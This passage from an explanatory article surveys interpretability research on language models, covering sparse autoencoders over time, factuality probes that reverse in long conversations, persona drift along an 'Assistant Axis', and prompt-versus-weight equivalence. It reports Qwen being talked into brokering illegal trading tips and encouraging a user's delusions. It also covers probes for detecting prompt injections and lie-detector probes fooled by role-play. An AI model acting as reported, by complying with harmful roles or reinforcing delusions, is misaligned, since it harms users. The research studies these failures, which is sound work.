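where s_j is the cosine similarity to the preceding token in text j, and s_own is the similarity within the same text. With two texts and similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the term is 0.37. If the latents never changed at all, both similarities would be 1 and the term would rise to 0.69. The lowest loss therefore goes to latents that stay similar within a text but differ between texts.

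Bhalla and colleagues tested the result on questions from MMLU, an exam benchmark with 57 subjects. Probes on the Temporal SAE's latents identified a token's subject, and the question it came from, better than probes on BatchTopK or Matryoshka latents did. They identified its part of speech about as well. However, Luo and colleagues found that the reserved latents did not clearly persist longer than the others. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which proposes SAEs for larger chunks of text, notes that Temporal SAEs still learn to reproduce the activations of individual tokens.

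Turn-averaged SAEs avoid this by never seeing individual tokens. Their input is the mean activation

x̄ = (x_1 + … + x_n) / n

over the n tokens of a turn. Details that vary from token to token mostly cancel, while a property present throughout the turn remains. In one example, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on a chatbot's reply from a collection of recorded conversations, which wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn-averaged latents active on this reply included one for incorrect answers to puzzles about digits. The latents of a per-token SAE covered digits and arithmetic but not the mistake.

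Der and colleagues chose that example by hand, but they also tested 2,000 turns with a language model as judge. The judge chose the turn-averaged latents as the fuller description of the turn in 87.9% of pairwise comparisons. However, it picked the right text from ten candidates 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95.0% of the time with the most strongly active per-token latents. Averaging captures more of a turn's general character but loses details that make the turn recognisable.

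Using one set of latents per turn also makes long conversations easier to analyse. For a 250-token conversation with ten turns, a graph of how latents in four layers influence each other would have about 5,000 nodes, compared with about 128,000 if every token had its own latents.

The main benefit of Persistent SAEs is that the fitted rates help find contextual latents without labels. Luo and colleagues joined questions from different subjects and trained probes to identify the subject at each token in Gemma-2-2B. A probe on the slowest 1% of latents scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for the complete set. The reconstruction was as good as an ordinary SAE's, but the slow latents were harder to describe from individual passages than the fast ones.

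Luo and colleagues then looked for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. They gave Gemma-2-2B records of agents at work and used probes to try to detect an injection from its activations. Probes on fast latents and ordinary SAE latents were the most accurate at the end of the suspicious passage, but their accuracy fell towards chance over the next 350 tokens, while the slow latents kept more of the signal. Pushing activations along the slow latents' directions also shifted the model's answer when asked whether an injection had occurred.

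The carried-over state probably can't explain such a long memory. The slow latents that Luo and colleagues list for Gemma-2-2B have λ between about 0.77 and 0.92, so their states lose half their value in roughly three to eight tokens. After 350 tokens, practically nothing would remain. If those latents are typical, the signal survives because the model's later activations keep reactivating the same latents. Luo and colleagues name this reactivation and the decaying state as the two likely sources.

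None of these designs is best at everything. *Crosscoding Through Time: Sparse Feature Discovery Across Sequence Positions* (2026; unrelated to the study of training checkpoints with the same main title) introduces temporal crosscoders and a set of tests for methods of this kind. Temporal crosscoders did best in both artificial settings but in only two of the four realistic ones, and no other design did best in more.

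### Does "predictable" mean that the prompt made it?

In the dentist's message, the Monday direction was stored in both cases, and the token and its activation were identical. The method assigned Monday to the new part at the first mention and to the predictable part at the second. The two cases differed in whether the message had already mentioned the day, which has no bearing on where the model got its representation of Monday.

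The slow latents of Persistent SAEs show the same thing in real text. They respond to subjects such as cosmology, Banach spaces and muscle cars. A latent is in the dictionary because it is useful across many documents, so these are much more likely to be stored features than features created by a particular prompt. They are slow because a document about cosmology tends to remain about cosmology. The persistence largely disappeared in spliced sentences, where the subject kept changing, which supports this explanation.

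The reverse error is also possible, because something that the prompt created can appear in the new part. If a prompt declares a new order for the week and then asks its first question, the activation before the answer has to represent a relation that the model has not yet used. A mixture of earlier activations may not contain it. All four combinations can therefore occur:

| | Predictable from earlier activations | New at this token |
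|---|---|---|
| Stored feature | "Cosmology" in the middle of an article about it | "Cosmology" at its first mention |
| Context-built structure | A word's place on the grid late in a long walk | The first use of a newly declared order |

The graph-tracing result doesn't remove the ambiguity either. In a 500-token walk over nine words, each word occurs about 55 times, so the model's stored representation of "apple" is as predictable as the word's position on the grid. The predictable part can therefore contain both.

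The directions also don't show whether a representation comes from training or from the prompt. Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable codes mainly used about 2,000 dictionary entries and the new codes mainly used about 8,000 others. But both sets of entries are fixed after fitting, so even a grid that exists only in one prompt is expressed using those entries.

The two distinctions overlap in practice. Structure that a model infers from many examples builds up slowly, so the predictable part is a sensible place to look for it. A researcher could test what a predictable code contains by putting the same nine words on a different random grid and checking which parts of the code change to match the new arrangement.

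## Do directions keep their meaning over a conversation?

Researchers usually fit a probe or a steering vector on short prompts, but people want to use it in conversations that can run to hundreds of messages. A direction that means one thing in the first message may mean something else later. Lampinen and colleagues tested this with probes for factuality and ethics, and found that some of the probes' readings reversed.

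### Measuring a reversal

Their main model was Gemma 3 27B. They gave it yes-or-no questions, each followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer. This let them see how the model represents an answer it wouldn't choose itself. They then trained a probe to tell factual answers from non-factual ones, using only general questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. A separate set of questions covered the subject of each conversation.

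The probe gives answer a to question q a score φ(q, a), which is positive when it classifies the answer as factual. If a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, the margin for a set of questions is

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)]

The margin is positive when the factual answers score higher overall and negative when the non-factual answers do. The next table shows invented scores for two invented questions before and after a conversation about chakras, the energy centres of some spiritual traditions.

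| Question | Factual answer | Scores before (factual, non-factual) | Difference | Scores after (factual, non-factual) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a surgeon see chakras? | No | 2, −3 | 5 | −1, 2 | −3 |
| Are chakras invisible on an X-ray? | Yes | 1, −1 | 2 | −1, 1 | −2 |
| Margin | | | 7 | | −5 |

Lampinen and colleagues also balanced their questions so that "Yes" was the factual answer to half of them. A probe that merely favoured the word "Yes" would therefore have a margin of about zero. Lowering all the scores by the same amount wouldn't change the margin. But because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can make it negative even if most questions keep their order.

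### The opposite-day control

The earlier "opposite day" example came from this study. The gap between factual and non-factual answers shrank when the user asked for opposite answers, then reversed during the two examples that followed. A probe for ethics also reversed. Both results appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

Gemma's own answers changed as well. It answered 99.0% of the general questions correctly with no earlier conversation, but only 11.8% on opposite day. This suggests that a probe trained only on ordinary prompts can't distinguish the factual answer from the answer the model ought to give. Chat models learn to answer factually, so in those prompts the two are nearly always the same.

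Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the factuality probe with opposite-day examples in its training data, labelled according to the facts, so that it had to identify the factual answer even when the prompt called for the opposite one. They used this new probe for the conversations that followed.

### Conversations that changed the readings

One conversation, taken from an earlier paper, was about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as if it had, then asked their questions.

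The refitted probe gave roughly the same readings for general facts, but the margins for questions about each conversation's subject became negative. Gemma's own accuracy followed a similar pattern.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
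| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The reversal didn't depend on who had written the replies. When the researchers reused the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the readings changed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn.

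Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings barely moved after Gemma had supposedly written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name.

Representations shifted less in the 12B version of Gemma 3 than in the 27B version, and hardly at all in the 4B version. Larger models may adapt their representations more, or the smallest one may be worse at following a long conversation.

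A single exchange could partly undo the change. The researchers added a message telling Gemma that it was under evaluation, followed by a reply in which Gemma criticised its earlier claims about chakras. The probe's readings on chakras moved back towards the facts, but the margin didn't become positive again. Unexpectedly, the margin for general facts fell, even though Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. So the probe's readings don't just reflect Gemma's answers.

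The effect of steering can also change over a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, at the token just before the answer, that made "Yes" more likely in an ordinary prompt. After the chakra conversation, steering the same way made "No" more likely. After the consciousness conversation, it still made "Yes" more likely, so a direction that works as expected in one long conversation may not in another.

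### Facts, roles or a broken probe

The results could mean that the direction never represented factuality, that the conversation changed how the model represents facts, or that the probe failed on material unlike its training data. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) had similarly noted, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, that when a prompt gives a model a character with different beliefs, it's unclear whether the model is lying, has changed its own beliefs, or is only playing a role.

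Lampinen and colleagues favour role-play as the explanation. It accounts for the swings during the argument and for the weak effect of stories, where the model is plainly writing fiction. It also explains why replayed text works, since a script can establish a role no matter who wrote it. If so, the direction might track what is true according to the role the model is playing, which would also explain why the opposite-day control wasn't enough.

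| What the direction could track | Answer it would favour in an ordinary prompt | On opposite day | On chakras, after that conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | Factual | Factual | Factual |
| The answer the model ought to give | Factual | Non-factual | Non-factual |
| What the current role takes to be true | Factual | Factual | Non-factual |

The opposite-day examples rule out the second row, but the refitted probe's training data fit the first and third equally well. Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and reverses it, so their beliefs still match the facts. A believer in chakras means what they say, but the training data included no roles with false beliefs like this. The probe's training therefore didn't favour tracking the facts over tracking the role's beliefs.

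Other probes sometimes track a role or an instruction instead of the facts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed a factual answer and the character's answer after the same character prompt, so a probe couldn't use the prompt to tell them apart. Their score is the chance that a probe ranks a factual answer above a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is a complete reversal. In Gemma 3 27B, an honesty probe made with the method of Zou and colleagues scored 0.982 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, but 0.201 when both followed the character prompt.

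Further tests suggested why. In one, the prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The honesty probe scored 0.000, so it always ranked the answer that followed the instruction higher. In another test, the character privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but is free to give either answer. A probe trained on plain true and false statements scored 0.000 in Gemma 3 27B, so it always ranked the character's belief above the correct answer. The same kind of probe scored 0.791 in Llama 3.3 70B and 1.000 in Gemma 4 31B, so what a probe tracks also depends on the model.

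However, von Klinski and colleagues also found a direction that mostly tracked the facts. They added to the probe's training data questions that the model was prompted to answer wrongly, much like the opposite-day examples. This probe scored 0.900 on the characters in Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues had used, and 0.976 in Llama 3.3 70B. Information about the facts evidently remained available while the models were in character. The lowest score was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books in Gemma 3 27B.

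Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also found that characters had little effect on the readings, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They then used a probe to compare false claims the figure would have accepted, such as that light travels through an aether, with other false claims on similar topics. The prompt lowered the scores of the accepted claims less than those of the others, but the accepted claims still scored as false. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character moved the accepted claims by only 5% of the distance between typical false and true statements. In a model with emergent misalignment, false claims about historical atrocities moved by 28% of that distance.

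These results seem to conflict with the reversals in Gemma, but a difference in the prompts might explain why. A system prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" explicitly asks the model to play a role, much as a request for a story does, while the chakra conversation led the model into its role without an explicit request. Differences in method could also explain it, because Von Klinski and colleagues used single questions, not long conversations, and recorded activations at the end of the reply, not at the word "Yes" or "No".

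A wrong answer doesn't show that a model has lost the right one. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes reasoning models whose users kept disputing a correct answer. In the most common kind of failure, the written reasoning still reached the correct answer, but the final answer became wrong. If the conversation had erased the facts, the correct answer should have disappeared from the reasoning too. This evidence comes from text rather than activations, and a user's objections are not the same as a new role.

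Failure outside the training data is also part of the explanation, but the probe probably hadn't stopped working altogether. The refitted probe still worked on general facts after the conversations, and it worked on the questions about consciousness and chakras before them. Only the combination of the conversations and these questions caused the reversal. If the direction had lost all connection with the questions, the margin should have been close to zero. Instead it was strongly negative, which means that the activations still separated the two kinds of answer along the direction, but in reverse order.

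Some probes fail more generally. Lampinen and colleagues also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent readings on yes-or-no questions. They ran it 100 times and kept the 70 probes that could identify general facts in an ordinary prompt. After a long conversation, many of these did worse than chance even on general facts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues had already found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) that irrelevant text could noticeably change a statement's position along such directions.

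For opposite day, the first probe most likely tracked the answer the model ought to give. For the longer conversations, the evidence suggests that the direction tracks something close to what counts as true for the model's current role. If so, the direction keeps its meaning, and the conversation changes which answers count as true for the role. However, the readings would be the same if the conversation gave the direction a new meaning.

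To test whether the model has a stable representation of the facts, one could train a probe on many long conversations, with roles that hold true and false beliefs, then apply it to new ones. If the probe separated true answers from false ones regardless of what the role believed, the model would have one that the earlier probe had missed. Refitting the probe within a single conversation wouldn't be enough, because the old direction with its sign reversed would also separate the answers.

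Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they used few conversations and few concepts, and that the question itself may affect the role the model adopts. They also couldn't test whether the factuality direction influences an answer, because they recorded it after the answer. The steering test used a different direction, so it doesn't show whether the factuality direction has this influence.

### Drift away from the assistant

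A more direct way to study roles is to measure how far a model has moved from its usual one. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same questions as themselves and as up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They averaged the activations over each set of answers, as the persona vector method does, and defined

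Assistant Axis = (average for the default assistant) − (average over the characters)

Projecting a reply's activations onto this axis shows how close the model is to its default role. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. During coding and writing tasks, the models being tested stayed within the assistant's usual range. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI, the kind of conversation that reversed Gemma's readings on consciousness.

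The position of a reply on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the movement was less gradual than the word "drift" suggests. The message's content explained 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model close to the assistant, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. The quick swings during Gemma's argument with itself fit this pattern.

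The axis seems to be at least partly stored in the model before chat training. When Lu and colleagues added it to base models, which have had no chat training, the models more often completed "My job is to" with a supportive profession such as therapist or consultant. The conversation determines where the model is on the axis.

Some evidence suggests that the axis keeps its meaning as a conversation continues. In one example, the user persuaded Qwen to act as a broker of illegal trading tips, and its activations moved far from the assistant along the axis. After several practical questions, they returned to the usual range. Qwen had consistently complied with harmful requests before then, but it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs. However, roles that are equally far from the assistant can differ in harmfulness. Qwen moved about as far when playing an angel as when playing a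 demon, but it gave more harmful answers as the demon.

Lu and colleagues also used the axis to prevent drift, with a method called activation capping. If v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest permitted projection, they replace each activation h with

h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0)

With τ = 5, the cap adds 3v to an activation whose projection is 2, which brings the projection to 5, and leaves an activation with a projection of 7 unchanged. Capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that assigned a harmful role, without lowering scores on tests of ability. In a replayed conversation where Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions, the capped model answered more cautiously. But the cap applied from the first token, so the result doesn't show whether pushing along the axis would still work after the model had drifted.

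Lu and colleagues measured the Assistant Axis and Lampinen and colleagues measured factuality, but neither group measured both. Capping Gemma's activations along the Assistant Axis during the chakra conversation would test whether the change of role causes the reversal. If it does, the factuality readings on chakras should stay closer to the facts with the cap.

Real coding sessions appear to be less stable than the simulated ones. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, took snapshots of long sessions and asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it liked best. A model that normally says it has no preferences might choose Python. After one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 3, than after meaningless text of the same length. The change was often there at the first snapshot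 and didn't grow steadily.

Ding and colleagues found that a short exchange reminding the model of its role restored its usual manner in nearly all the models they tested it on, although control exchanges suggested that almost any such interruption might help. They compared only the models' answers, so it isn't clear whether the activations had moved along the Assistant Axis.

Steering vectors can also become less useful over a conversation for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports tests of fixed interventions that steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept for 20 turns. With a standard difference-of-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and about the concept fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, which steers within a subspace, the share fell only from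 93% to 80%, and replies mentioned the concept slightly more often by the end. In that case the intervention still had its intended effect, but the text became less fluent.

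## Is the effect of a prompt different in kind from a change of weights?

The chakra conversation changed Gemma's activations and answers while its weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning could also have taught the model to praise chakras, by permanently changing its weights. For the output at a single token, the two methods are interchangeable, because some change to the weights would reproduce any effect a prompt has on that output.

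### One token, one matrix

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved this for a transformer block, in which attention comes first and the MLP second. Let a be attention's output for some token without the context, and a′ its output with the context. The MLP starts by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix W, and the rest of its computation depends only on the product. Adding the context therefore changes Wa into Wa′. To get the same result without the context, we need a matrix M that satisfies

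(W + M)a = Wa′

which means that Ma must equal W(a′ − a). As long as a isn't zero, this matrix works:

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying M by a gives W(a′ − a), because aᵀa equals ‖a‖² and the two cancel. M has rank one because it is a single column of numbers times a single row. Of all the matrices that satisfy the equation, M has the smallest sum of squared entries, so it changes W the least.

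Suppose W is the 2-by-2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the context moves attention's output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Then a′ − a is (0, 1), M has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and W + M has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying W + M by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), the same result as multiplying W by (1, 1).

The same context moves another token's output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Multiplying W + M by (0, 1) gives (0, 1), so the update M has no effect on this token. M acts only on the part of a vector that lies along (1, 0), and (0, 1) is perpendicular to that. This token needs a separate update, with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which has no effect on the first token.

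### From one block to whole models

In a real transformer, attention's output also goes straight into the residual stream, bypassing the MLP. The update to W can't reproduce that part, so Dherin and colleagues add a′ − a to the bias at the end of the MLP. This second change amounts to a steering vector for one token. When they made both changes in all ten layers of a small transformer, its outputs without the context matched its outputs with the context to about one part in a million.

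Many current models have no such bias. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, found other weights that can take its place, such as a list of scaling factors at the end of the MLP in Gemma. They proved that exact updates also exist for the block designs of Llama, Falcon and Mixtral, and for any number of layers. Once the first layer's output matches the original, the second layer receives the right input, so the same argument applies to it.

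They tested this by asking Gemma 3 1B for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then removed the prompt, recomputed the weights before each new token, and got the same tokens as before. In a less precise number format, only 87.5% of the tokens matched, but a more stable version of the update raised this to 100%. The method also worked when the prompt included an image.

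The original analysis mainly covered the last token and the first block. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends it to every position and every block, and each position again gets its own rank-one update.

The result also explains why a single activation isn't enough to tell whether it came from a prompt or from the weights, since some weight change would have produced the same activation.

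### Does the model run gradient descent?

The update describes the prompt's effect, but the model never carries it out. The theorem doesn't show that a model trains itself on its prompt, because it holds for any text and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained model that can't learn anything from a prompt. It also holds for recurrent networks, which never got above chance on Chan and colleagues' in-context test. Computing M also requires a′, which means running the model with the prompt first.

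Dherin and colleagues do write the updates as gradient descent, the procedure that training uses. As the context grows by one token at a time, the equivalent weights change step by step:

W_(i+1) = W_i + G_i

For a step size h, each change G_i is exactly one step of gradient descent on the loss −trace(G_iᵀW) / h, because the gradient of that loss is −G_i / h. Any sequence of changes, even random ones, can be written this way. The researchers acknowledge that the form is only algebra, and that any real content has to come from the particular steps.

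They offer two better pieces of evidence. First, with a simplified kind of attention and hand-picked weights, the update equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the prompt's examples, which proves that a transformer could work this way. Second, in a transformer trained to fit linear relationships from examples, a far simpler task than language, the updates pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples.

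On language, the evidence points the other way. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave three language models labelled examples from six text classification datasets and trained simple classifiers on the same examples. On average, the models' answers were closer to those of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks up the most similar examples, than to those of a classifier trained by gradient descent. When the examples were barely relevant to the question, the language models did better than both classifiers, probably because they could use what they had learned in training. The study compared only answers, so it doesn't identify the mechanism either, but the results fit what is known about attention heads that look up and copy.

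### A single patch for every token

For a prompt's effect to last, one fixed change to the weights would have to work for every token. In the example above, adding the two updates together gives a matrix that is right for both tokens, but those two tokens determine all four of its entries. Suppose the context also moves a third token's output from (1, 1) to (1, 2). The combined matrix gives (2, 2) for that token, so no fixed matrix is right for all three. The matrix with the smallest total squared error is off by a third on each token.

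| Token | Without the context | With the context | With the best fixed patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.67, 1) |
| Third | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (1.33, 2) |

A language model's matrices are much larger, so a change to them can match a prompt's effect exactly on more tokens, but a prompt can affect an unlimited number of continuations.

Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, computed such compromises for Gemma 3 1B. They ran the model on examples of a task with and without the instruction, and fitted one matrix per layer by least squares. They also fitted one vector per layer, and the best choice was the average of a′ − a. This is the difference of means that representation engineers already use for steering, so the theory gives a reason for a method they adopted because it worked.

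| Task | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the patch and no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish to English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| French to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Invented dictionary with 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dictionary with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The patch is a weight change that remains after the prompt is gone, and for simple tasks it loses little accuracy. The drop for capitals is harder to explain, because the model's weights already stored the capitals and the patch only needed to convey the task. Accuracy on the invented dictionaries also fell a lot when the questions were worded differently from those used to fit the patch. So the patch had stored the format along with the content, much as function vectors do.

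### Evidence and priors

Prompts and steering vectors can also stand in for each other in a model's behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues describe both as changes in the model's degree of belief in a concept, such as a personality it might adopt. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a concept after seeing some evidence are the odds beforehand (the prior) multiplied by how much better the concept explains the evidence than its absence does. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On this account, examples in the prompt supply the evidence and steering shifts the prior:

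log-odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the multiple of the steering vector that the researchers add, and N is the number of examples. They fit the numbers a, b, γ and α to the model's behaviour. This a is unrelated to the attention output above. The exponent 1 − α makes each further example count for less than the one before, in line with earlier measurements. The steering term follows from the linear representation hypothesis. If the projection onto a direction gives the log-odds of a concept, adding m times that direction raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The probability of behaving according to the concept is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

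Suppose b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the evidence is the square root of the number of examples.

| Steering m | Examples N | Prior with steering | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 36 | −6 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16 | −4 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 64 | −8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 64 | −6 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 36 | −4 | 6 | 2 | 88% |

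Each lever can compensate for the other. Steering towards the concept reduces the number of examples needed for even odds from 36 to 16, and steering away from it raises the number to 64. In general, the concept becomes more likely than not at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Near this point, a small change in either lever changes the model's behaviour a lot. This matters for safety because a long prompt full of harmful examples can have little effect until it reaches a certain length, and then a large effect.

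To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question, they placed up to 128 example questions with answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. They fitted the formula to results at some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at others. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98 over five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples were needed for even odds of an answer that fitted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97. Qwen, Gemma and a 70-billion-weight version of Llama gave similar results, and the large Llama needed only a few examples. The fit was weaker (0.87) for traits that the model showed readily without examples.

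In a further test, the model classified sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative instead of adopting a persona. The examples in the prompt switched the meanings of the labels, so that "negative" could mean good news, for example. The model had learned the ordinary meanings in training, so the switched ones started with a low prior that the examples had to outweigh. A steering vector made from the contrast between ordinary and switched labels moved the model in the same direction as adding examples did. The formula fitted here too (0.96), though the model needed many more examples than it did for the personas.

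### What a good fit leaves open

The formula describes behaviour, and different mechanisms could produce the same curves. Adding to the logit for "Yes" adds the same amount to its log-odds against "No". So if the examples and the steering vector each add to that logit, the formula holds even if nothing inside the model resembles a belief. The model could perhaps produce the evidence term by looking up the answers to similar statements in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues leave open how a model would carry out the inference, and they note that the formula fits averages over many questions better than individual answers.

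Behaviour can't establish that steering acts on the prior either. In the table, raising m from 0 to 1 has the same effect as going from 36 examples to 64. Steering is treated as a change to the prior, and examples as evidence, because steering adds the same amount under every prompt, but this is true only within limits. When steering was too strong, the model's answers fell back to chance even after many examples. In Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

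The account also assumes that the model already has the concept and the prompt only brings it out. That's reasonable for a narcissist, and perhaps for switched labels, since there are only six ways to assign three labels to three meanings. It's much less reasonable for a random grid of 16 words, which has trillions of possible arrangements. A model can hardly have a stored prior for each, so it would have to build the arrangement from smaller parts, such as pairs of neighbouring words.

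### What lasts, and at what cost

Even when a prompt and a weight change produce the same output, they differ in how long the effect lasts. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) compares the places where a model can keep a new ability, from the weights at the centre to the context at the outside. Writing to the context takes fewer resources than writing to the weights and the result is easy to read, but it doesn't last as long, recall is less stable, and there is less room.

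Changing a model's weights can also have lasting side effects. Fine-tuning a model to do one task without examples can make it worse at learning other tasks from examples in the prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) studies this in a simplified model whose best weights can be worked out exactly, and traces the harm to changes in the attention weights. A prompt can't do this kind of lasting damage, because deleting it restores the model's original behavior.

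Fine-tuning can also make prompts more effective. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on artificial text about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes, much like short encyclopedia entries on landmarks. The model learned the facts but failed on the equivalent of prompts like "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," which required it to infer from the examples that a country should come next. After fine-tuning on such prompts for half of the subjects, it could answer them for the other half too. The facts about those subjects were already in the weights, so fine-tuning must have added a way for the model to use examples to retrieve them. The same prompt had a different effect after the weights changed.

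### Which generalises better?

In Chan and colleagues' tests, only one of the two sources held the answer. A direct comparison gives one copy of a model some material in its prompt and fine-tunes another copy on the same material. The largest recent one, *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026), used 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. The material was strings from invented languages, such as digit sequences that follow a hidden grammar, so no model could have seen it before. The test was whether a model gave new correct strings a higher probability than strings with one token added, removed or replaced. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

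Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, each model family averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning also did better in most models with the same number of strings, although Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B did nearly as well in context. When the researchers changed rules of the grammar, the two methods did about equally well, and only on the language most similar to the original.

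The choice of tokens mattered more for in-context learning than for fine-tuning. In-context learning was worst on strings made of tokens that the model had barely seen in training, probably because a prompt can only use the representations that the weights supply, while fine-tuning can improve them. The correlation between the two methods' errors across strings was positive but fell as the model was given more strings. So even when the model learned the language by both methods, it seems to have learned it differently by each.

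Models tend to draw inferences better from facts in a prompt than from facts learned through fine-tuning. The literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". The same model usually can when the statement is in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found this advantage for reversed statements and for syllogisms, where the model has to combine two statements to infer a third. A likely reason is that a prompt makes both halves of a statement available at once, while fine-tuning only teaches the model to predict the second half from the first. The gap was smaller with nonsense words. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data included inferences the model had made in context, so part of the problem is that the original data doesn't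 include those inferences explicitly.

Models also memorise facts long before they can use them. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026), models could recite new facts almost perfectly after a few passes through the data. But their accuracy on questions that required chaining facts together never rose above 61%, and larger models still had a gap between reciting facts and chaining them. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) connects this to the state that the surrounding context puts a model in during fine-tuning. Changing that state while the model learned a fact changed how it could retrieve the fact later.

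These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. One test uses new strings from the same grammar, which resemble the training data, so many passes of fine-tuning help. The other reverses a fact, which requires the model to use a single statement in a new way. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues for updating weights, but accepts that neither method is better in general and that reliable updating on a large scale is still unsolved.

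### How much each can hold

A prompt can hold only what fits in the model's context window, so Ghosh and colleagues had to limit their comparison between models to 32 examples, the most that all 18 models could take. Fine-tuning has no such limit, but it changes weights that also store everything else the model has learned.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, a preprint from the company Hassana Labs, put the two on one scale by counting how many bits each saves the model when it predicts an answer. For a prompt or a fine-tune alike, the average saving is

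bits stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair is what the model gains just from learning what kind of answer to expect. The decoding loss is what it fails to use. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any model.

For example, suppose a dataset records which of eight equally common cities each person lives in. Knowing a person's city is worth 3 bits. Suppose also that a model not trained on this dataset puts only half of its probability on these cities. Learning which eight cities appear in the dataset is then worth 1 more bit.

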